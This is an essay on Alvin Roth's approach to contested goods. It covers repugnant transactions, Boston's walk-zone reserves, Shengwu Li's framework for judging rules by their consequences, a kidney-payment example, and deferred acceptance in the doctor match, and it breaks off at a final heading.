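# Judging allocation rules for contested goods by their consequences: Alvin Roth's market design and its critics

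## Contested goods and what a market designer does

Market design is the branch of economics that writes and tests rules for matching people with one another or allocating goods, with or without prices. Market designers have worked on how new doctors find hospital jobs, how cities assign children to schools and how kidney patients find donors. Alvin E. Roth, a Stanford economist who shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in economics with Lloyd Shapley for such work, has since applied the same approach to contested goods, which are goods and services whose exchange or sale people dispute on moral grounds, such as sex, drugs, kidneys and help in dying. Roth judges a rule for such a good by what happens once people respond to it, compared with what would happen under other rules. His critics, many of them philosophers, think this leaves out part of what is wrong with selling certain things, or settles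 too quickly which results are good.

Roth uses the death of Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the economics Nobel, as one of his cases. In 2024 Kahneman celebrated his ninetieth birthday with his family in Paris, then flew to Zurich to end his life with medical help. According to Audioboom's *The right to choose to die*, he went abroad because New York, where he lived, did not permit it. Other American states did, but only for patients whom doctors expected to die within six months, and Kahneman did not qualify. *Sex, Drugs, and Death* (2026), an interview with Roth on the podcast The New Bazaar, includes parts of the email Kahneman left. He wrote that he was still active and enjoying much of his life, but that his kidneys were failing, his mental lapses were growing more frequent, and "the miseries and indignities of the last years of life are superfluous."

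Kahneman wanted help to die and the clinic was willing to provide it, but many people who never met him think nobody should be free to buy or sell that help. Some believe that suicide and assisting it are grave sins. Others fear that frail people will feel pressured into it, or that patients will stop trusting doctors who might shorten lives. The dispute is old. Hippocrates had his students swear never to help a patient die, and Roth comments that he would hardly have put this in the oath if nobody had been asking for such help.

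### Marketplaces, and the markets around them

Economists use the word "market" broadly, and Roth more broadly than most. On Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, he began with the stock exchange, where one Microsoft share is as good as another and price alone determines who gets what. Hiring is also a market, though an employer and a worker have to choose each other and the wage alone does not decide the match. So is the assignment of children to public school kindergartens, where cities do not use prices at all. Roth does not count families or armies as markets. All markets draw out what people privately know and want and use it to decide who gets what. An allocation mechanism is the rule for making that decision. Examples include an auction and a school-assignment program that uses parents' ranked lists and each child's priority at each school to give every child a single offer.

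Roth (2018), in *Marketplaces, Markets, and Market Design*, uses "marketplace" for the infrastructure, rules and customs through which people exchange information and make transactions. A marketplace is part of a larger market. Uber, for example, is a marketplace in a market that includes Lyft, the city's taxis and everything else a person might use to get across town. Designers mostly design marketplaces, and people who dislike the rules of one can often transact outside it.

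One example from Roth's field is the clearinghouse that matched new American doctors with hospitals. In the 1970s it tried to accommodate couples by placing one partner first and then removing every job in a different city from the other's list. This often gave couples two jobs in the same city, but it took no account of which pair of jobs they wanted. Growing numbers of couples turned the jobs down and made private arrangements with hospitals, which the organisers had no power to prevent.

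A legislature that bans a sale is in much the same position. Its rules apply only inside its borders, and the larger market continues outside them. Kahneman's flight to Zurich, like the couples' telephone calls, was a way to act outside the rules.

### What makes a transaction repugnant

Roth calls exchanges like Kahneman's "repugnant transactions", a technical term that does not mean he finds them repugnant. Roth (2007), in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, applied it to exchanges that have willing suppliers and demanders but that other people's aversion limits or prevents. Roth (2016), in *Undue Incentives and repugnant transactions*, a set of slides on paying organ donors, starts from a simple definition in which some people want to make the transaction and others think they shouldn't be allowed to. That definition is too broad because it includes transactions that hurt bystanders,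 who have an obvious reason to object, so Roth added a condition about what the objectors can observe. His 2026 book keeps this condition. Roth (2026), in *Moral Economics reviewed in American Journal of Transplantation*, reproduces a review by the transplant surgeon Michael Rees that quotes the book's definition. It requires that all the parties want to take part, that others think they shouldn't be allowed to for moral or religious reasons, and that those others "can't detect that the transaction has taken place unless someone tells them."

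Roth's definition requires willing parties, who are easy to identify in the case of Kahneman and the clinic. Heroin is harder because, as Roth conceded in 2007, one may doubt whether an addicted buyer is willing in the sense economists normally intend. It is harder still when people disagree about who the parties are. In vitro fertilisation usually creates more embryos than doctors implant, and Roth observed on Mindscape that someone who believes an embryo is a living person will see a massacre where others see a way to have children. For that objector, IVF has unwilling victims, so by Roth's own definition it is not a repugnant transaction. Classifying it as one therefore means taking a side. The definition works best when both sides agree on who the parties are.

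The objectors' reasons are moral or religious. Roth told Thought Economics that the idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1780 used "antipathy" for disapproval that is not based on how an action affects the happiness of the people involved.

Another of Roth's conditions for calling a transaction repugnant is that outsiders cannot easily detect it. His clearest example is same-sex marriage. Two people want to marry and others think they should not, yet nobody can tell that a couple is married unless the couple makes it known, for instance by wearing rings. The condition works as a rough test for harm. If people would learn of a transaction only from a newspaper, it probably has not harmed them the way smoke from a factory would. In 2018 Roth restated the condition in economic terms, reserving "repugnant" for cases in which negative externalities (harms to people outside the transaction)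 are hard to identify or measure.

I would not treat these two wordings as equivalent, and nor should the reader.

A harm can be real even if no single objector can see it. If legal assisted dying slowly eroded patients' trust in their doctors, no outsider would notice the effect on the day of a given death, but it would still harm people who had no part in that death. Such harms are hard to measure and may still be large.

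Three neighbouring categories fall outside the definition.

A ban on selling something is often a sign that some people want to buy it. In 1998, sixty per cent of California voters approved a law against selling horse meat for people to eat, which they needed because some Californians come from places where horse is a delicacy. California has no law against selling drinks made from other people's saliva, because people find the idea disgusting and nobody would order one.

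A factory that pollutes the air harms people who never bought its products, and they can see and smell the pollution. Economists have long had remedies for this ordinary kind of harm to third parties, such as taxes and regulation. Trade in pollution permits is a separate matter, and Roth's 2007 catalogue of repugnant markets includes it because some critics objected to the very idea of selling a right to pollute.

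A contract killing has a willing buyer and a willing seller, but the victim has not agreed to it. Roth gives this as one reason bans on murder have much more support than bans on drugs.

Few real markets fit the definition perfectly. Shops that sell pornography can change a neighbourhood, and some people who sell sex do so under coercion. Roth told the journalist Peter Coy, in an interview published in full in *Horsemeat, Prostitution and Kidney Sales*, that his book is about all sorts of controversial markets, not only repugnant ones. The philosopher Debra Satz uses a different category, the "noxious market", which is objectionable because of its harms or the weakness of its participants.

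### How repugnance moves

Roth's 2007 catalogue includes cadavers, mercenaries, ticket scalping, short selling, the sale of church offices and dwarf tossing. Its main lesson is that the boundaries of acceptable trade move in both directions. Christians once widely condemned lending at interest, which is now routine in most of the world, though many interpreters of Islamic law still forbid it. Indentured servitude was once a common way for Europeans to pay for passage to America, but today an American may not sell himself into it. As debt became more respectable and servitude less so, legislators changed bankruptcy law and stopped sending insolvent debtors to prison or into bondage.

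Whether people accept a transaction depends on place as much as time. Prostitution is legal in Germany and surrogacy is illegal, while the reverse is true in California. Roth concluded in 2018 that nobody can rank transactions on a single scale of repugnance. Small differences between transactions can also matter a great deal. Many places ban dwarf tossing, in which a large person throws a small one, often in a bar and for a fee. Wife carrying, in which large men run an obstacle course with small women on their backs, has a world championship, and the winner traditionally gets the woman's weight in beer.

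After French towns banned dwarf tossing in the 1990s, a man who had earned his living by it sued and won, but lost on appeal in 1995, when the Council of State held that the activity affronted human dignity. He took his complaint to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, arguing that there was no work for dwarves in France and that dignity consists in having a job. The committee sided with France. Roth reads its decision as treating human dignity as a public good that the spectacle used up. If that reasoning is sound, almost any moral objection can become a claim of harm to third parties, and the distinction between the two, on which Roth's definition rests, becomes less clear.

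Charging money often makes a widely accepted exchange suspect, as with loans, adoption and sex. In 2007 a woman in Massachusetts or California could sell her eggs for fertilisation and donate them for research, but could not sell them for research. Roth sorted the worries about money into three: that a price turns people or their parts into objects, that a large payment coerces the poor, and that allowing harmless sales gradually leads to terrible ones. He also explained some of these laws more mundanely, by the fact that cash sales are easier to police. On this explanation, California stopped restaurants from serving horse meat but left home cooking alone because nobody could inspect it.

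Not every objector is sincere. Roth suspected that life insurers played on public unease when they lobbied against firms that buy up the policies of dying patients, and some supporters of the horse-meat ban sold beef. The catalogue is a collection of striking cases, not a theory, and Roth concluded in 2007 that repugnance is hard to predict. He was more certain of its force, calling it a constraint on markets "every bit as real as the constraints imposed by technology". He compared legalizing kidney sales to transplanting pig kidneys into people, because he thought either might end the shortage but neither would happen soon.

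### Better off by whose lights?

Economists tend to find all this exasperating because they think in terms of Pareto improvements, changes that leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off in their own judgment. A sale between two willing adults seems to be one. But someone appalled that kidneys are for sale may well be worse off in her own judgment once the sales are legal, and whether that should count is a moral question that the definition does not settle.

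Boston's school officials gave children priority at schools that an older brother or sister already attended. Roth and his colleagues offered them two designs, one of which would have let two families trade priorities, without paying each other, when each preferred the school where the other had priority. Both families would have gained, but the officials rejected that design because they had granted the priority to keep siblings together and did not think families were entitled to trade it.

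Pareto improvements are rarer in practice than in textbooks, even when no one has moral objections. When American gastroenterologists moved from scattered early hiring to a national match, some modest training programmes at hospitals with excellent residents stood to lose, because they had been hiring those residents before other programmes could. Some of these programmes opposed the change. Roth infers that a marketplace usually has to be working very badly before most of its users will agree to replace it.

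Roth's *Moral Economics* (2026), published in May, is about disagreement of this kind. He told Carroll that his earlier popular book, *Who Gets What and Why* (2015), was an optimistic one about broken marketplaces that economists could repair. The new one is about markets that are hard to repair because people do not agree on how they are broken. It covers contraception, abortion, surrogacy, prostitution, alcohol, opioids, blood plasma, kidneys, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and assisted dying. Roth offers no single verdict on these, and he says he has no good suggestions on heroin. He is not a libertarian, and he told Coy that good regulations help markets work well. *Moral Economics in Japanese; with commentary by Fuhito Kojima* (Roth 2026) excerpts a commentary in which Kojima, an economist, calls the book's conclusion a far cry from "market fundamentalism".

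Consequentialism is the view that acts or rules are right or wrong only because of what they bring about. Deontology holds that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. A Catholic who thinks assisted suicide would be wrong even if it harmed nobody else is reasoning deontologically, while someone who opposes it because frail patients will come under pressure is reasoning from consequences. Roth told The New Bazaar that his own view "isn't entirely consequentialist", and he accepts that people may hold some things to be simply wrong. He argues only that some people will get around bans on things they want, and that supporters of a ban should look at what happens as a result, whether or not they think it bears on the morality of the act.

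## What judging a rule by its consequences means

A rule's purpose is what its makers wanted from it. Its allocation is who ends up with what. Its consequences are the allocation and everything else that follows from having that rule instead of another. Roth judges a rule by its consequences. In practice, people often judge a rule by its purpose and assume that its consequences will match. Boston did this for years with its school places, where nobody thought the transaction itself immoral.

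### Boston's walk zones

In 1999 Boston stopped using race and ethnicity to decide which children went to which public schools. Many residents wanted to return to neighbourhood schools, while others wanted parents to keep choosing schools across the city. The school committee compromised by giving children from the "walk zone", the area around a school, priority for half of that school's seats. All applicants would compete for the other half on equal terms. *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013) reprints the official reasoning, which was that priority at every seat would limit the choices of families with no school nearby or too few seats in their nearby schools, but that the committee also wanted to respect families who preferred a school close to home.

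The purpose of this rule is on record, which is unusual, but its results were puzzling. Local children had first claim on half the seats and a fair chance at the rest, so they should have held well over half the places at popular schools, yet they held about half. Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018), in *Reserve Design*, traced this to the order in which the city's algorithm filled the two kinds of seat, a detail that nobody had debated.

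Suppose a school has 100 seats and keeps 50 of them for local children. A hundred local children and a hundred from elsewhere apply. Each child has one lottery number, which breaks ties. Local children hold 50 of the best 100 numbers, as they would on average.

Without any reserve, the best 100 numbers get in, and 50 of those children are local.

If the school has a reserve and fills the reserved seats first, as Boston did, those seats go to the 50 local children with the best numbers, who would all have got in anyway. The other 50 local children have numbers outside the best 100, so all the open seats go to children from elsewhere. The school admits 50 local children, as it would have with no reserve.

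If the school fills the open seats first, they go to the children with the best 50 numbers, 25 of whom are local. The reserved seats then go to 50 of the 75 local children still waiting. The school admits 75 local children, although the reserve is the same size as before.

*Recommendation on Algorithm Processing*, Pathak and Sönmez's 2013 slides for the city, separates two disadvantages that Boston's order created for local children. Once the reserved seats are filled, 50 local children compete with 100 others for the open seats. These 50 also have the worst lottery numbers, because the local children with good numbers already have places. A fresh lottery for the open seats would remove only the second disadvantage. Local children would then win about a third of the open seats, or 17, for a total of 67.

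The real system behaved much like the example. Dur and colleagues re-ran Boston's assignments for 2009 to 2012 with the families' own rankings and the same lottery numbers. The city had placed 47.2 per cent of the 8,333 applicants to one of the main entry grades in a walk-zone school. With no reserve, the figure would have been 46.2 per cent. Filling the open seats first would have raised it to 54.8 per cent, and giving local children priority at every seat would have raised it only slightly more, to 57.4 per cent. The official split was 50-50, but they estimated that the system worked more like 10-90.

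The economists who studied the system had not foreseen this either. In *Minimalist Market Design*, Sönmez (2023) dates the effective loss of the priority to 2005, when Boston adopted a matching algorithm that he, Roth and others had helped to design. *Reversing Reserves* (Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez, 2020) presented choices about reserve systems to 1,013 participants in an American survey panel and found that people tend to ignore the order in which places are filled, which can lead them to support policies that serve their own aims badly. A person's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule does what she wants.

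Pathak and Sönmez suggested that the city alternate between reserved and open seats and draw a second lottery number for the open ones. They left the size of the reserve to officials, telling them "this is up to you". Residents now had the same facts but still disagreed. Supporters of neighbourhood schools wanted the error corrected because, they said, it had kept hundreds of children out of schools near their homes. The Metropolitan Area Planning Council fought to keep the existing order, arguing that any further advantage for local children would do the most harm to Black and Hispanic pupils, who depended more on schools outside their walk zones. Carol Johnson, the superintendent, decided that the walk-zone priority should go because it did almost nothing while parents believed it helped them.

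The school committee agreed, approving a new plan by six votes to one on 13 March 2013, according to the Harvard Graduate School of Education. Roth (2013) reported on his blog that the plan would end the walk-zone preference and let each family choose from a computer-generated list of at least six schools, based partly on distance from home.

Sönmez has turned cases like this one into a general method. The economist starts with an institution's mission, checks whether its rules achieve it, and fixes only what gets in the way. The method suits Boston because the committee had written down its purpose. It is harder to apply to contested goods because people who support the same ban may want fewer sales, protection for the poor, or a public statement that the practice is wrong, and a ban can achieve one of these aims but not another.

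### Two functions

In Boston, the allocation did not serve the purpose of the rule. An allocation is also distinct from its consequences. In *Ethics and Market Design*, the economist Shengwu Li (2017) distinguishes an outcome from a consequence. An outcome is a partial description of the world, such as a list of which child got which seat or a set of prices and quantities. A consequence is a full state of the world. The consequences of a market in carbon permits include the temperature of the earth in two thousand years, and those of a kidney exchange include the health of people who never took part in it.

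In Boston, the consequences of the walk-zone rule would include how far children travelled, who their classmates were, and many families' false belief that living near a school gave them an edge. Researchers can measure some of these consequences. *Simulating Alternative School Choice Options in Boston*, an MIT study, estimated how families would choose under each plan the city was considering, then compared the plans on access to good schools, distance from home, bus coverage, diversity and community.

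Designers usually do not know what participants want, so Li's idea of a consequence also includes the results a rule would produce under every possible set of preferences. Two clinics with different rules might treat the same patients this year, even though only one of the rules would cope with a rush next year. On Li's account, those rules already have different consequences.

In his notation, D is the set of feasible designs and C is the set of possible consequences. A function f from D to C maps each design to its consequence. A second function, v, assigns each consequence a judgement, for instance that it is desirable, or that we are obliged to bring it about. The judgement on a design d is then v(f(d)). Economists study f, while v is a question for ethics.

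The function f accounts for everything people do in response to the rule, including evading it. If d is a ban on selling kidneys, f(d) is the world that results from the ban, including any black market and foreign travel, rather than a world without kidney sales. Most of what Roth says about bans is a claim about f in this sense. Stanford (2026) reports that he presents his view of drug bans as an empirical observation, not a moral judgement.

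Disagreements that sound moral are sometimes about f. Li imagines someone who thinks a market in kidneys would be exploitative because she expects a low price, with only poor people selling. If the price turned out to be high, every sale came with health insurance and well-off people sold too, she might change her mind without giving up any of her values, because she had been wrong about what the market would lead to.

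For v, economists usually use preference utilitarianism, the view that only people's welfare counts, that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, and that there should be as much of it as possible. Li grants that this is convenient, since economic models already include preferences, but he doubts that it is obviously true. He cites a survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments in which only 24 per cent accepted consequentialism of any kind, against 26 per cent for deontology. The survey doesn't settle which view is right, but an adviser whose case depends on preference utilitarianism will have trouble persuading officials who reject it. Li thinks economists should instead measure what matters under reasonable moral views without choosing among those views, which he calls informed neutrality.

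### Can the rule itself matter?

If v depends only on consequences, two designs with the same consequence must receive the same judgement. Li thinks this is too restrictive. He gives the example of a university that could predict students' course preferences from their demographic characteristics and assign courses without asking, leaving students about as satisfied as if they had chosen for themselves. Li holds that letting them choose would still be better, because they would then be responsible for their own courses. He therefore lets v depend on the design as well as the consequence, making it a function on D × C, the set of pairs of a design and a consequence.

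Some complaints about markets don't need this larger model. Medieval church officials sold indulgences, which believers thought would shorten their punishment after death, and spent the money on crusades and cathedrals. An economist might have told Pope Leo X that every sale was a Pareto improvement, but Li thinks Leo would have been unwise to listen, because selling a sacred ritual changed what it meant. The sales caused that change, so it belongs in C, and an economist who left it out described the consequences badly. The case of Li's students does need the larger model, because the results are supposed to be the same and only the way of reaching them differs.

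A consequentialist can still count the choosing as part of the consequence, because a world in which students chose their courses is different from one in which a computer assigned them. Li concedes in a footnote that this is equivalent to valuing the procedure separately, and credits the economist Amartya Sen with the idea of a "comprehensive outcome" that includes the procedure.

If a rule's consequences can include the fact that somebody broke a promise or sold a kidney, almost anyone can claim to judge by consequences, including people who object to the sale whatever follows from it. The instruction to look at the consequences then gives no guidance. For Roth's purposes, it seems better to count the act of selling as part of the design and to use "consequences" for what the design leads to. People can then say openly whether they object to the sale itself or to what the design leads to.

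### Three rules for kidneys, with invented numbers

A hypothetical country is considering three rules for kidney transplants from living donors. The first bans swaps and payment, so donors may give a kidney only to their intended recipient, and surgeons perform 100 transplants a year. The second also lets donors swap, so that each one's kidney goes to the other's intended recipient, and surgeons perform 130. The third lets hospitals pay donors. Surgeons then perform 180, and 60 of the paid donors are poor. For simplicity, each transplant counts as one life saved.

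One way to judge the rules is to count only the lives they save. Another subtracts 1.5 from that count for each poor person who sells a kidney. A third treats payment as wrong in itself, so it excludes rules that allow payment and compares the rest by lives saved.

| Rule | Transplants | Poor paid donors | Lives alone | Lives minus 1.5 per poor paid donor | Payment ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
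| Ban | 100 | 0 | 100 (third) | 100 (second) | 100 (second) |
| Swaps | 130 | 0 | 130 (second) | 130 (first) | 130 (first) |
| Payment | 180 | 60 | 180 (first) | 90 (third) | not allowed |

Swaps do better than the ban in every column, so people who hold any of these three views can agree to allow swaps without settling anything else. Their agreement depends on the list, because someone who thought it wrong to exchange organs at all, even without money, would reject swaps.

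Whether payment beats swaps depends on v. Let w be the amount subtracted for each poor paid donor. Payment then scores 180 − 60w, which exceeds the swaps' 130 only if w is below about 0.83, and the ban's 100 only if w is below about 1.33. If w is 1.5, payment scores 90, worse than the ban. Data about transplants cannot settle what w should be. A preference utilitarian might even make it negative, reasoning that the donors took the money because they thought it made them better off.

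The weighted count and the outright exclusion of payment lead to the same choice here, but they could lead to different choices if the facts changed. Suppose that a better-designed payment scheme still produced 180 transplants but drew only 20 poor donors. The weighted count for payment would rise to 150, ahead of swaps, and someone who judged by it ought to switch to payment. Someone who rules out payment would still reject the scheme, even if it produced 1,000 transplants or attracted no poor donors at all, because this person's v depends on the design. Evidence about paid donors could therefore settle the argument only for the first person.

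Even economists, who are used to thinking about trade-offs, sometimes exclude a design outright. Li reports that Stanford's economics department lets graduate students pick their offices in turn. An auction would give more information about how much each student wanted a particular office, but it might spoil the egalitarian habits of people who share the space. The department could have tried to put a value on those habits, but ruling out money was simpler.

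### What Roth asks of people who disagree

Roth's view is not entirely consequentialist, so he can accept that v may depend on the design. Speaking to Thought Economics, he distinguished opposition on principle, which does not depend on results, from opposition meant to prevent an expected harm, and said that most public debate shifts between the two without anyone noticing.

He then divides the argument over heroin into three questions: whether taking the drug is wrong, how many people would become addicted under different laws, and how many addicts we are willing to let die when we could treat them. Roth describes the last question as empirical, which seems mistaken. A survey could measure how many deaths voters would accept, but how many they *should* accept is a question about v, and is at least as hard as whether taking heroin is wrong.

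Much of Roth's programme does not depend on answering such questions. According to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow, he asks whether a ban reduces the behaviour, what unintended effects it has, and whether regulation would serve society's goal better. Only the last question presupposes a goal that people share. The answers can also count against reform. In Next Big Idea Club's *A Nobel Economist Explains Why Some Markets Make Us Uneasy*, Roth says that experiments with decriminalising drug use "have shown the potential to make cities less livable".

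Roth does make one argument that bears on morality. Philosophers have a maxim, usually traced to Kant, that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Roth told The New Bazaar that we have discovered we cannot eliminate heroin, so what to do about it "stops being a purely moral question". In Li's terms, we can have a duty to bring about a state of the world only if it lies within f(D), the set of consequences that some available rule would produce. Li's example is a school official who feels obliged to find a system that is efficient for students and free of what economists call justified envy. Economists have proved that no system can guarantee both, so the official has no such obligation.

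The heroin case is less secure than that, because Li relies on a proof and Roth relies on experience. Experience shows only that the laws we have tried did not eliminate the drug. The maxim also rules out a duty to bring about a world without heroin, but not a duty never to license its sale, since a state can fulfil that duty by not issuing licences.

Many deontologists care mainly about duties of this second sort, which concern what we do and not how the world turns out. In the commentary on *Moral Economics* that Roth posted, Kojima introduces the maxim and then asks whether it is truly moral to continue a policy that has missed its goals for decades. The maxim alone does not settle this question. A law that fails to abolish a practice may still reduce it, and a person may think the state should refuse to take part in the practice even if the law does not reduce it.

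Roth told The New Bazaar that he does not condemn people whose morality leaves out consequences, but that somebody still has to treat the addicts and keep the city livable. Contested markets raise moral questions, he said, but "they're also questions about how to govern cities and how to run markets". A deontologist can accept this, and may even have a duty to help the addicts.

### The declaration

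At the end of *Moral Economics* Roth asks each side to state the bad consequences of its own view. He adapted the proposal, which Kojima describes, from Frank McCormick, who writes a newsletter in favour of compensating kidney donors. Under it, an opponent of payment would begin by saying she understands that her position results in the deaths of tens of thousands of kidney patients a year, and that she believes her arguments are important enough to justify those deaths. Roth, who advocates trials of payment, admits in his own declaration that giving a kidney may turn out to have been a bad decision for some donors. The host of The New Bazaar worked out a version for sex work, and Roth agreed with him. In it, an opponent of legalisation would have to acknowledge that the trade will remain dangerous and that traffickers will keep supplying it.

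In the invented country, someone who prefers swaps to payment would say that she accepts 50 fewer transplants a year, while someone who prefers payment would say that he accepts 60 poor people a year selling a kidney. Both statements are true and uncomfortable to make. Stating a rule's drawbacks this way also guards against the mistake that people made in Boston, because it is hard to do without asking what the rule does.

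Real declarations are harder to write, because people disagree about f as well as v. The estimate of "tens of thousands" of deaths depends on how many more kidneys payment would bring in, and an opponent who expects payment to drive away unpaid donors has no reason to accept a number she thinks is wrong. It would be fair to ask her for her own estimate, and whether she would change her mind if it proved too low.

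The two declarations are also lopsided, at least in Kojima's telling. The opponent of payment must own up to mass death, while Roth owns up to a risk that some donors will regret their decision. His opponents fear instead that nearly all the sellers will be poor, or that people will come to think of kidneys as merchandise. To take those fears seriously, Roth would have to say that he accepts these outcomes too, or explain why he does not expect them. In his defence, he is proposing trials, which would expose far fewer people than a national market and which a government could stop.

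A deontologist can certainly make the first half of the declaration, that people will die whom payment would have saved. This is a fact, and most deontologists think such facts matter, even if other things matter too. She may object to the second half. Calling her arguments "important enough to justify those deaths" suggests that she weighed the deaths against her principle and found the principle more important. Someone with a high w does that, but a person who rules out payment has not weighed it against anything.

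Roth could meet her objection by asking her to say instead, "I understand that some patients will die whom payment would have saved, and I believe it would be wrong to save them in that way." She would still have to face the deaths, as Roth wants, but she would not have to describe her reasons as a consequentialist would. A strict absolutist might find even this statement pointless, because he thinks the number of deaths has no bearing on what is right, but he could hardly object that it is false.

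Another complaint is that the declaration treats failing to save people as if it were killing them. Much depends on whether opponents are accused of causing deaths or allowing them. A writer on Econlib (2012) wondered whether opponents of kidney sales might themselves seem repugnant one day, for being "willing to cause innocent people to die". Frank McCormick (2026), in *A Shocking Story of Opposition to Kidney Exchanges*, writes of people "willing to allow kidney failure patients to die". Most of us think there is a large difference between the two. A person who does not give to famine relief, for example, has not murdered anyone. The difference doesn't matter to someone who counts only lives, as in the first of the three standards above, because the total is the same either way.

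Roth's wording does not literally equate letting people die with killing them. He says that deaths result from a position, and deaths can result from an omission. But asking someone to "justify those deaths" is rather like addressing a killer, and a supporter of the ban may reasonably protest that kidney disease, not she, killed these patients.

Her protest is weaker than it looks, because a ban is not just a failure to help. Suppose a man is drowning and a bystander agrees to throw him a rope for fifty dollars. If I walk past, I have failed to save him. If I hold the bystander's arm until the man drowns, I have done something much worse, and saying that the water killed him would not excuse me much. A law against paying donors looks more like holding the bystander's arm, because it threatens to punish two willing people for an exchange that would keep one of them alive.

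Still, the law forbids many acts that would save lives. Surgeons may not take a kidney from an unwilling man, even if the patient in the next room will die without it. That prohibition also results in deaths, perhaps many, but nobody asks its supporters to make a declaration about them, because taking the kidney would wrong the man who lost it. So whether a ban on payment is like holding the bystander's arm or like forbidding the theft of organs depends on whether paying a donor wrongs him, even when he agrees. Roth's opponents often think it does, at least when the donor is poor. They and Roth could disagree about this even if they agreed on every number in the declaration.

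## What counts as a successful allocation mechanism

Most marketplaces have no written purpose like the one Boston's school committee adopted. People in a job market want many different things, and nobody speaks for all of them. For these cases Roth uses more practical tests, asking whether people can find one another, have time to choose, and can safely say what they want. He developed these tests largely by studying the market for new American doctors, which had failed all of them by 1950.

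### Thick, uncongested and safe

Roth (2009), in *What Have We Learned from Market Design?*, calls a marketplace thick when a large enough share of its potential participants come together ready to deal with one another. Thickness brings congestion, because people need time to consider many possible partners. A marketplace has to allow that time or make transactions quick enough that people can consider several before settling. It also has to be safe, meaning that people do no better by dealing outside it and have no need to disguise what they want inside it.

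Around 1900 it became customary for new American doctors to start out in a supervised hospital job. Interns and residents did much of the work in teaching hospitals, so hospitals competed for the good ones, partly by making offers slightly earlier than their rivals. Roth (2012) describes in his Nobel lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Market Design*, how this pushed hiring earlier. By the 1930s hospitals were hiring around the New Year before graduation, and by 1940 they were hiring two years before graduation. Medical journals ran editorials against going any earlier, and everyone agreed, but a hospital that waited would find the best students gone.

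Economists call this unravelling. Hospitals were choosing students before they could see most of their grades, and students were choosing specialties before they had tried them. Roth imagines a student who gets an A in anatomy, takes a surgical post after her second year, and discovers in her third that she faints at the sight of blood. She also had to answer the offer without knowing what other offers might follow. Hiring was spread across many thin markets instead of one thick one.

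Medical schools ended the race in 1945 by agreeing to withhold transcripts and references until a set date. Hospitals then made their offers at about the same time, and the market became congested. The rules that year kept an offer open for ten days. Suppose a student has an offer from her third choice, and her second choice has told her she is near the top of its waiting list. Neither she nor anyone else has a reason to answer before the tenth day, so the waiting lists do not move. On the tenth day some students accept their third choice, hear from their second a few hours later, and accept that as well. By the time they tell the third-choice hospital, everyone on its waiting list has taken another job.

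In 1946 the organisers cut the ten days to eight, but everybody still had the same reason to wait. In 1949 the medical schools' association proposed that offers stay open for at least twelve hours, and the hospitals' association thought that was too long. By 1950 hospitals were telephoning students and demanding an immediate answer.

The medical associations then set up a clearinghouse. Interviews would continue, but afterwards students and hospitals would each send a ranked list to a central office, which would work out who went where. *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), a House Judiciary Committee staff report hostile to the whole system, describes an episode that bears on safety. The first proposed algorithm penalised students who put an ambitious choice at the top of their lists. Medical students noticed and wrote an alternative called the Boston Pool Plan. The president of the medical schools'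 association reportedly replied that it had spent $100,000 on its own plan and that he didn't give a damn whether any of them got an internship. The students voted en masse not to take part, the organisers gave in, and the first match, in 1952, used the students' algorithm.

### Deferred acceptance

In 1984 Roth showed that the algorithm used to match doctors to hospitals was equivalent to one that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley had published in 1962, ten years after hospitals began using theirs. Gale and Shapley called their algorithm deferred acceptance because no acceptance is final until applications stop.

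In a small example, three children, i1, i2 and i3, want places at three schools, s1, s2 and s3, which have one seat each. Each child has preferences over the schools, and each school has a priority order over the children, which a district might base on distance or on where a child's siblings go.

| | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 prefers | s2 | s1 | s3 |
| i2 prefers | s1 | s2 | s3 |
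| i3 prefers | s1 | s2 | s3 |
| Priority at s1 | i1 | i3 | i2 |
| Priority at s2 | i2 | i1 | i3 |
| Priority at s3 | i2 | i1 | i3 |

In each round, every child without a provisional place applies to their favorite school among those that have not yet rejected them. Each school compares its new applicants with the child it already holds, keeps whoever has the highest priority regardless of who applied first, and rejects the others.

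| Round | Applications | Provisional places | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i1 to s2; i2 and i3 to s1 | i1 at s2, i3 at s1 | i2 |
| 2 | i2 to s2 | i2 at s2, i3 at s1 | i1 |
| 3 | i1 to s1 | i1 at s1, i2 at s2 | i3 |
| 4 | i3 to s2 | i1 at s1, i2 at s2 | i3 |
| 5 | i3 to s3 | i1 at s1, i2 at s2, i3 at s3 | none |

After the fifth round nobody has anywhere left to apply, and the provisional places become final. The procedure always ends, because no child applies to the same school twice.

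The result is a stable matching, meaning that no child and school would both prefer each other to what they have. Child i3 would rather be at s1 or s2, but each of those schools has a child with a higher claim. The same reasoning holds for any number of applicants. A doctor ends up at her third choice only because her second choice filled its places with people it preferred, so calling that hospital would not get her a place.

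A mechanism is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting preferences. Deferred acceptance has this property for the side that applies. The property can fail when schools' acceptances are final in every round, as in the version Boston once used and later replaced with deferred acceptance. In the example, immediate acceptance gives i1 the seat at s2 and i3 the seat at s1 in the first round. i2 then applies to s2, where she has the highest priority, but it is full, so she goes to s3, her last choice. If she had lied and listed s2 first, she would have got it. Under deferred acceptance she gets s2 whether she lies or not. Immediate acceptance tries to give as many children as possible their first choice, but parents who report that choice honestly may get a worse school than they could have got by lying.

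The side that receives applications has no guarantee that honesty is safe. Suppose Dr Ames prefers North Hospital and Dr Baker prefers South, while North prefers Baker and South prefers Ames. If the doctors apply, both get their first choice. But if North pretends that Ames is unacceptable, she applies to South, which drops Baker to take her. Baker then applies to North, which gets the doctor it wanted. Roth proved in the 1980s that no stable mechanism can always make honesty safe for everyone, although he thinks it is quite safe for both sides in a market as large as the one for doctors.

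Both outcomes in that example are stable, but one suits the doctors and the other suits the hospitals, so stability does not settle whose wishes come first. The 1952 algorithm was equivalent to the version in which hospitals apply. In 1995, after a crisis of confidence over whether the match served students properly, its organisers asked Roth to redesign it. He and Elliott Peranson, whose firm helped run the match, aimed for stable results as favourable as possible to applicants. Hospitals have hired through their version since 1998.

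### A limit on what anyone can ask

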